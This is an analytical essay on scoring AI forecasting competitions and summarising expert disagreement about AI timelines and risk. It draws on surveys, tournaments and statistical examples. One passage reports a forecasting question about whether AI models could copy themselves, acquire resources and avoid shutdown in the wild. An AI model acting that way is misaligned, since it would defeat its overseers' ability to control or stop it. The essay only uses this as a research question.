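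Todd found a more technical mistake in some of his own forecasts. On a benchmark, going from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings. A forecaster who sees a two-point gain and expects two more points will underestimate progress once scores reach 10%. Todd says that by the end of 2025 he had corrected this mistake and stopped splitting the difference between the two trends, and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. If others made the same errors, the anomaly may come from forecasting mistakes that people can fix rather than from something permanent about AI.

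However, Alexander reports that some experts don't think there is a problem. The calculation with six benchmark questions shows how they could be right. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives the fast trend a 50% chance, then half the time their forecasts will be too low on nearly every question. Someone who counts the misses will find dozens, though they all come from one unlucky call. Forecasts also haven't always been too low. In the AI Digest survey for 2025, the median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact, and the median for SWE-Bench was too high.

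The repetition from year to year is harder to attribute to chance. If we treat each year as a single question and assume that a calibrated forecaster is too slow in half of all years, the chance of four slow years in a row is 1 in 16. Successive years aren't fully independent, and four is a small sample, so this is only suggestive evidence of a bias. The single 5% forecast adds little, because events with a 5% chance should happen one time in 20.

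People can also use the anomaly as an excuse to ignore unwelcome forecasts. In July, Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's blog, described asking two AI forecasters for the chance of a US–China treaty to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. One said 1% and the other 2.2%. Alexander, whose movement has put a lot of money and energy into achieving such a treaty, set the figures aside, partly because AI experts have beaten superforecasters at predicting the course of AI. He admits that this is "a bad look". His reason is also weaker than it seems, because the experts won mostly on questions about what AI can do, not on what governments will agree to.

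Nardo gives evidence that technical questions need different forecasting skills from social and political ones. Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year forecast written in 2021, correctly predicted chatbots that write notes to themselves, AI agents, and that the largest training run in 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. But it also predicted AI propaganda on a larger scale than anyone has seen so far, and an internet split into separate ideological systems. The technical forecasts in *AI 2027* are also roughly on track, but it predicted that China would centralise its AI companies by mid-2026, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with each other.

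So an organiser shouldn't give forecasters extra starting money in one field because of their record in another, for example by giving superforecasters more in a competition about AI capabilities because they predicted elections well. In the tournament, even accuracy on short-run questions had almost no correlation with people's views of long-run risk.

### Checks for skill

The simplest check is to enter a few dummy forecasts that follow fixed rules. One always gives 80% to the faster outcome, another always gives 80% to the slower one, and others extend the trend from the past quarter, year or three years. If an expert can't beat the dummy that leans the same way, the expert's wealth is evidence only that the lean suited the period. On the tournament's four AI results, the fast dummy would have beaten the experts by about 200 to 1. The slow dummy is needed too, because entering only the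 fast one today would rely on knowing which way the last few years went.

A second check is to split the questions by date and see whether the winners of the first period also win the second, as they should if they won through skill rather than luck. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports a correlation of 0.65 between performance in one year and the next among forecasters in the project, the research team that first identified superforecasters, which is strong evidence of lasting skill.

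With fewer questions, the same people would look much less consistent. A correlation of 0.65 implies that lasting differences account for about 65% of the variation in a year's scores and luck for 35%. If each year had a tenth as many questions, the variation due to luck would be ten times as large, and the correlation would fall to about 0.16. The Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest with about fifty questions a season, shows a similar pattern. Partway through the summer 2026 round, Astral Codex Ten found that only two humans and two AIs from the spring's top ten were in the top ten again. If 200 equally good forecasters had taken part, an average of 0.5 would have repeated by chance, so the result reflects some skill but a great deal of luck.

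Splitting AI forecasts by date has another weakness. If progress is fast in both periods, a forecaster who always predicts fast progress will win in both and appear to have lasting skill. To test for skill, either the pace of progress or the questions need to differ between the two periods.

The third check uses questions on which a general lean toward fast or slow progress doesn't help. Suppose two entrants start with equal money. The fast entrant gives 80% to each of six milestones, while a more selective one gives 70% to four of them and 30% to the other two. If all six happen, the fast entrant ends with about 12 times as much money as the selective one. If only the four that the selective entrant favoured happen, the selective entrant ends with about 7 times as much as the fast one. The selective entrant's knowledge can therefore be rewarded only when some milestones fail to arrive on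 time.

An organiser can make this more likely by asking which milestone AI will reach first instead of how soon it will reach each one. The question "Will AI reach 90% on OSWorld before it reaches 90% on Cybench?" gives no advantage to someone who expects both scores to rise quickly. The organiser can also ask about quantities that the same forecaster would expect to move in opposite directions. For example, fast AI progress might raise AI companies' revenue but also strengthen public backlash, and people who agree about the revenue may disagree about the backlash.

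Nardo's political questions would separate entrants in the same way. They include whether the United States and China will negotiate over AI or race, whether job losses will cause a populist backlash, and whether tensions over Taiwan will disrupt the supply of chips. Entrants can't answer these by extrapolating a trend. The questions test a different ability from forecasting AI capabilities, so the organiser should keep separate accounts for them. But if governments increasingly determine how fast AI develops, as Nardo expects, an entrant will need both abilities to forecast arrival dates well.

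### Fixed share and changes of regime

Ordinary Kelly betting handles such a shift poorly, because wealth won before the shift can keep an entrant ahead long after its forecasts have stopped working. In the 1990s, Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth developed a remedy called fixed share. In one version, every entrant pays a small fraction of its wealth into a pot after each question, and the organiser divides the pot equally among all the entrants, so that nobody falls too far behind to recover.

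The next table uses the 60% and 20% entrants from earlier sections. The first ten questions resolve "yes", then conditions change and every later one resolves "no".

| | Ordinary Kelly betting | With 5% paid into the pot each time |
|---|---|---|
| 60% entrant's lead after ten "yes" answers | 59,049 to 1 | 26 to 1 |
| "No" answers before the 20% entrant is ahead | 16 | 5 |

With fixed share, the market price adapts three times as quickly, but an entrant's wealth no longer equals the likelihood of its whole record. A cut-off at 1/20 of starting wealth would also never eliminate anyone if the pot took 5%, because every entrant would receive 5% of its original stake after each question. The organiser should therefore use fixed share to calculate a second market price, and use the ordinary accounts to decide who has survived.

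Choosing the size of the payment also requires a guess about how often the best forecaster will change. A pot of 5% suits a change every 20 questions or so, while 1% suits a change every hundred. Fixed share also responds only after the answers have started to change. If governments slow AI down in 2027, fixed share will move money towards the forecasters who expected this only once their predictions come true.

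## Whether the surviving set summarises expert disagreement

The surviving set of forecasts could be a good summary of expert disagreement even though survival doesn't prove that a forecaster is skilled. A good summary would show which views remain tenable, how far apart they are, how much support each has and why they differ.

The surviving set shows which of the entered forecasts have fitted the answers so far. Because the organiser reports complete distributions, readers can also see how far apart the survivors are at any date. The set is a worse guide to how many experts hold each forecast, since a wealth share measures how well the forecast has fitted the answers.

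Betting also doesn't show why forecasts differ. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) traced most of experts' disagreement about those effects to different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less of it to different beliefs about the pace of AI progress. Two bets on GDP growth could not have shown this. Better measurement doesn't settle such differences either. METR (2025) found that people still disagreed considerably about what measurements of AI's research ability imply. The organiser therefore has to ask entrants for their reasons and print them beside the numbers.

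### The set, the mixture and the range

Suppose three forecasts of transformative AI survive. The table gives their probabilities for each period and their wealth-weighted average. The medians are calculated by assuming that each forecast's probability is spread evenly within a period.

| | 2027–2030 | 2031–2040 | 2041–2060 | Later or never | Median | Wealth share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early forecast | 60% | 25% | 10% | 5% | 2030 | 50% |
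| Middle forecast | 15% | 45% | 25% | 15% | 2038 | 40% |
| Late forecast | 5% | 15% | 35% | 45% | 2058 | 10% |
| Wealth-weighted mixture | 36.5% | 32% | 18.5% | 13% | 2035 | |

An organiser could report this result in three ways:

- **The set:** three forecasts remain, and they put the chance of arrival by 2030 at 60%, 15% and 5%.
- **The mixture:** the chance of arrival by 2030 is about 37%, and the median is 2035.
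- **The range:** the survivors' medians run from 2030 to 2058.

The mixture is the most convenient summary for someone who needs a single probability, but it matches none of the three forecasts and hides the disagreement that the competition was meant to show.

The range shows that the surviving forecasts disagree, but it doesn't reflect how well each has done. If the early and late forecasts swapped wealth shares, the mixture's chance of arrival by 2030 would fall to 14.5%, while the range would stay the same. If the late forecast dropped out, the range would shrink from 28 years to eight, though the mixture's chance of arrival by 2030 would rise only to 40%. The range also ends in 2058, so it leaves out the 45% chance that one surviving forecast gives to arrival after 2060 or never.

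The surviving set with its wealth shares is the best of the three, because readers can calculate the other two from it. But it changes abruptly when an entrant crosses the cut-off. In the worked competition from the 2022 tournament, a cut-off of 1/20 removed the superforecasters, though they might have survived with narrower bins. The bin width could therefore determine whether the summary shows the experts alone or two groups whose median dates for advanced AI were 14 years apart, even though the mixture would be almost the same either way.

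A report that lists only the surviving forecasts can omit one side of a real disagreement because of how the organiser drew the bins. Listing the eliminated forecasts too, with their final wealth, avoids this.

### Showing the spread of a survey

A survey can show how many experts hold each view. Adamczewski's chart of the 2023 survey of AI researchers surrounds the median expert's curve with a band containing the middle half of experts' curves. For 2103, the band runs from 25% to 100%. The band lets readers see disagreement as well as uncertainty.

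Earlier charts of the survey showed a 95% confidence interval around the average curve. The interval was narrow because thousands of people had answered, so the average could be estimated quite precisely. A band containing 95% of the individual curves would have covered nearly the whole chart. Adamczewski suspects that some casual readers didn't realise how different the two are.

The headline dates depend heavily on how the analyst combines the answers. The survey asked some people about automating all tasks and others about automating all occupations, which should mean almost the same thing. Adamczewski merged the two questions, whereas earlier analyses kept them separate and averaged the experts' probabilities.

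| Method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert, both questions merged | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |
| Average probability, tasks | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Average probability, occupations | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |

Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that taking the median improves on taking the average, but "very high" confidence that showing the range of responses is an improvement. Changing the wording of the question moves the median of the average forecast by 63 years, so part of what looks like disagreement between experts comes from the question. People who quote the survey can also choose the wording that suits them. Of seven academic works that gave the result for at least one of the two wordings, six gave only the result for tasks, which has the earlier date.

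The band is limited as a summary because its edges don't follow any particular expert's forecast. The person at the lower edge in 2048 may not be the one there in 2103. The band also gives every respondent equal weight, whether or not their earlier forecasts came true. A surviving set consists of whole forecasts that have faced some test but, unlike the band, it doesn't reflect how many people hold them. An organiser with survey data could print each entrant's wealth share alongside the number of experts whose forecasts are close to that entrant's.

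Newer expert figures show less of the disagreement than Adamczewski's chart does. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel whether most panellists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The median expert gave this an 80% chance. If it happens, the median forecast is a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. A headline of "2050" would omit this condition, and multiplying 80% by 50% gives only about a 40% chance by then. The dates also describe a typical expert's uncertainty rather than the disagreement between experts.

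### Adopting a broad distribution

Ord thinks each of us should respond to the disagreement by holding a broad distribution. Anyone with a narrow one must think equally well-informed people are unlikely to see the matter more clearly, although they should about half the time. Many of the experts have broad distributions themselves. Ord reproduces forecasts that Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Erdil made in 2023 of when AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but the curves had similar shapes and overlapped a lot. Ord thinks mixing the three would be reasonable.

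Ord also suspects that some of the argument over timelines comes from people describing different parts of similar distributions. One person stresses that AI could transform the world within a few years and another that it will more likely take ten or twenty, and both can be right. Comparing their complete distributions would show that they have little to bet about, which is one reason to prefer the surviving set to any list of dates.

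A broad distribution is useful for planning. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have an impact and that transformative AI has a 1-in-5 chance of arriving sooner, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. Under the invented surviving forecasts, a similar project that pays off at the end of 2030 would keep 40% of its value if the early forecast is used, 95% with the late one, and 63% with the mixture. The mixture's figure can help someone decide whether to write the book, but explaining why two colleagues give opposite advice requires the separate forecasts.

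Ord suggests telling policy makers that leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably happen before 2040. That fairly describes the early and middle forecasts in the table, but the late one gives only a 20% chance by 2040. A broad distribution is advice about what to believe given that experts disagree. As a description of the disagreement, it has the same weakness as any other mixture.

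### Do performance weights help?

A mixture can weight every forecast equally or, as wealth shares do, give more weight to those that have done well. In the invented example, the chance of arrival by 2030 is 27% with equal weights and 37% when weighted by wealth.

There is good evidence that track records matter for short-range questions. The technical report *AIA Forecaster* (2025) cites research in which crowds often beat experts and superforecasters consistently beat the crowds. But choosing a few people with excellent records over hundreds of questions is different from weighting ten entrants by a few dozen answers. The Forecasting Research Institute found that in the 2022 tournament, a median without performance weights was already much more accurate than individual forecasters, and short-run accuracy gave little guidance on whose forecasts for 2100 to trust.

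The choice between an average and a median can matter more than the weights. A review by Epoch AI, with figures from around 2022, collected five models of when transformative AI would arrive, which gave probabilities of 15%, 20%, 21%, 78% and 88% for arrival by 2100. Staff members weighted the models by how far they trusted each one, not by past performance.

| Way of combining the five models | Chance of arrival by 2100 |
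|---|---|
| Median | 21% |
| Average with equal weights | 44% |
| Average with Epoch AI's weights | 54% |

The weights change the average by ten points, while using the median instead of the average changes the result by 23. Epoch AI warns readers to take the combined figures "with a large pinch of salt". One staff member gave half the weight to a model based on the history of AI research, while another gave it 8%.

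An organiser can defend wealth weights for the next round of similar questions, where the market price can't do much worse than the best entrant. The case for wealth weights is weak for arrival dates decades away, so the report should also give the equally weighted mixture. If the two forecasts differ widely, readers will know that the result depends on trusting short-run performance.

### Disagreements that short-run questions can't settle

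If two forecasts agree about the next few years, betting can't yet eliminate one and keep the other, even if they differ greatly about 2040. Suppose two forecasts agree on every question that resolves by 2030, and both give transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by then. One gives it a 70% chance by 2040, and the other 25%. Their wealth will be equal throughout the 2020s, whatever happens. If AI arrives in the 2030s, the first will have 4 times the wealth of the second. If it hasn't arrived by 2040, the second will have 2.5 times the wealth of the first. Both would stay above a cut-off of 1/20 in either case, even though this is the question on which they disagree most.

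Real forecasts show some of this pattern. When LEAP panellists forecast the longest task AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, the experts' median was 3.4 hours and the public's was 3 hours. But for the date when AI would manage eight-hour tasks, the experts' median was 2030 and the public's was 2037. Disagreement is also greater for later dates in Karger and colleagues' survey on the economy. Differences between experts account for 14% of the total spread in forecasts of the share of Americans in the labour force in 2030, and 52% for 2050. Each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the rest.

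In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tried to find short-run questions that would narrow a long-run disagreement. In April and May 2023, they brought together people they had chosen for their strong disagreement. Eleven were sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 were concerned about it. Participants read background material, argued on a forum and held video calls in pairs, where each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

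The sceptics' median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Some of the change had little to do with the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously.

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for questions that might explain the disagreement, most of which would resolve by 2030. They turned the best into forecasting questions. For each one, participants estimated how likely a "yes" was and how likely they would then think a catastrophe was. The question that narrowed the disagreement most was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the wild.

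For the pair of participants with the typical result, the numbers were as follows.

| | Sceptic | Concerned participant | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of "yes" by the end of 2030 | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance of catastrophe after "yes" | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Chance of catastrophe after "no" | 0.2% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Rosenberg and colleagues gave "yes" a combined probability of 22%. The average gap after the answer is then 21.7 points, only one point less than before. By their own logarithmic measure, the reduction is about 5%. The two sides would come closer mainly because the concerned participant would worry less after a "no", while a "yes" would move them further apart.

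Other questions would widen the gap on average. One was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say by 2030 that they had halved their own estimates of the risk. The concerned group would find the answer very informative, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered would not change their forecasts at all. People commonly argue about near-term economic effects and many AI capabilities, but these also explained little of the disagreement.

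The sides differed more on what powerful AI would do than on whether it would arrive. The median probability that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 was 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. Yet the concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and doubted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight and pointed out that many species died out after humans arrived.

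Betting on the METR question could still eliminate the sceptics. Their median probability of "yes" was 1%, while the concerned group's was 25%. After a "yes", the concerned group would lead by 25 to 1, enough to remove the sceptics under a leader rule with a cut-off of 1/20. But the median sceptic would then give catastrophe only a 1% chance, so the summary would drop the sceptics while they still disagreed with the concerned group about the risk. After a "no", the sceptics would lead by just 1.3 to 1.

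### Is it right to keep both?

One reply is that the surviving set should keep both forecasts when the evidence can't yet separate them. Choosing one or averaging them would imply knowledge that nobody has. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a different approach, the Delphi method, which gives experts anonymous feedback over several rounds to build a consensus. But when a disagreement has outlasted eight weeks of organised debate, reporting both views seems more accurate than pressing for one.

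The reply is convincing about forecasts that serious people hold, but the same leniency extends to any long-run forecast that starts sensibly. An entrant could bet the market price on every question until 2030, which would keep its wealth at the starting level, and then put 90% on transformative AI arriving in 2031. It would survive the starting-wealth rule even though nothing had tested its one distinctive claim. Unlimited numbers of such forecasts are possible, and the surviving set includes only those that somebody entered. The set can therefore be a fair summary of expert disagreement only if the organiser chose the entrants to represent experts' views.

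### What entrants gain by misreporting

Publishing only the survivors' forecasts gives experts a reason to move theirs towards the market price. Suppose an expert gives an event a 2% chance, the market price is 60%, and experts are eliminated if they fall below 1/20 of their starting wealth. If the event happens, an expert who forecast honestly keeps 3.3% of the starting amount and is eliminated, while one who stated 4% keeps 6.7% and survives. If the event doesn't happen, stating 4% multiplies the expert's money by 2.40 instead of 2.45. An expert who would be embarrassed to drop out therefore has a reason to double the stated probability, and if many entrants do this, the survivors will appear to disagree less than they do.

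A prize for finishing first has the opposite effect. Suppose ten entrants start with equal money and all believe an event has a 60% chance. If they all say so, they tie, and each has a 1-in-10 chance of winning a draw for the prize. If one says 90% instead, that entrant has a 60% chance of finishing alone in first place. Their money grows by 43% if the event happens and falls by 73% if it doesn't, so the exaggeration lowers the expected logarithm of their wealth but improves their chance of winning the prize. Kenneth Lichtendahl and Robert Winkler showed in 2007 that forecasters who want to beat one another should typically exaggerate towards 0% or 100%.

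Jens Witkowski and co-authors designed a contest that removes this incentive. The organiser holds a lottery for a point on each question, and entrants with better scores are more likely to win it. Whoever collects the most points wins the prize. If the questions are independent, entrants have the best chance of winning the prize when they forecast honestly. Because the lotteries add luck, the contest needs many questions to pick out a good forecaster.

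A simpler approach for a competition that aims to describe disagreement is to offer no prize for first place and publish everyone's results, including those of eliminated entrants. Neither step helps with the distant part of a forecast. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback on accuracy is slow and good short-run proxies are hard to find. An entrant's probability for 2060 will earn or lose nothing for decades, so entrants have little incentive to think hard about it or to avoid exaggerating.

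### What the report must state

A published result should include the following:

- **Entrants:** who or what took part, how the organiser chose them, which ones are related and how many experts hold similar views. The list should include eliminated entrants.
- **Questions:** the exact wording and bins, the dates on which entrants gave their forecasts, and each answer's effect on the wealth ratios. Readers can then see whether one result or one group of linked questions decided who survived.
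- **Cut-off:** its level, whether it applies to starting wealth or the leader's wealth, and who would have survived at half and double that level.
- **Wealth shares:** each entrant's starting and final share, with the wealth-weighted and equally weighted mixtures beside the separate forecasts.
- **Reasons:** a short explanation from each entrant of why its forecast differs from the others.
- **The untested part of each forecast:** how much of its probability lies beyond the last date that the answers cover. If the invented competition had settled everything up to the end of 2030, this would be 40% for the early forecast, 85% for the middle one and 95% for the late one. The report should also give the next date on which an answer could change the ratio between any two survivors by a factor of two or more.
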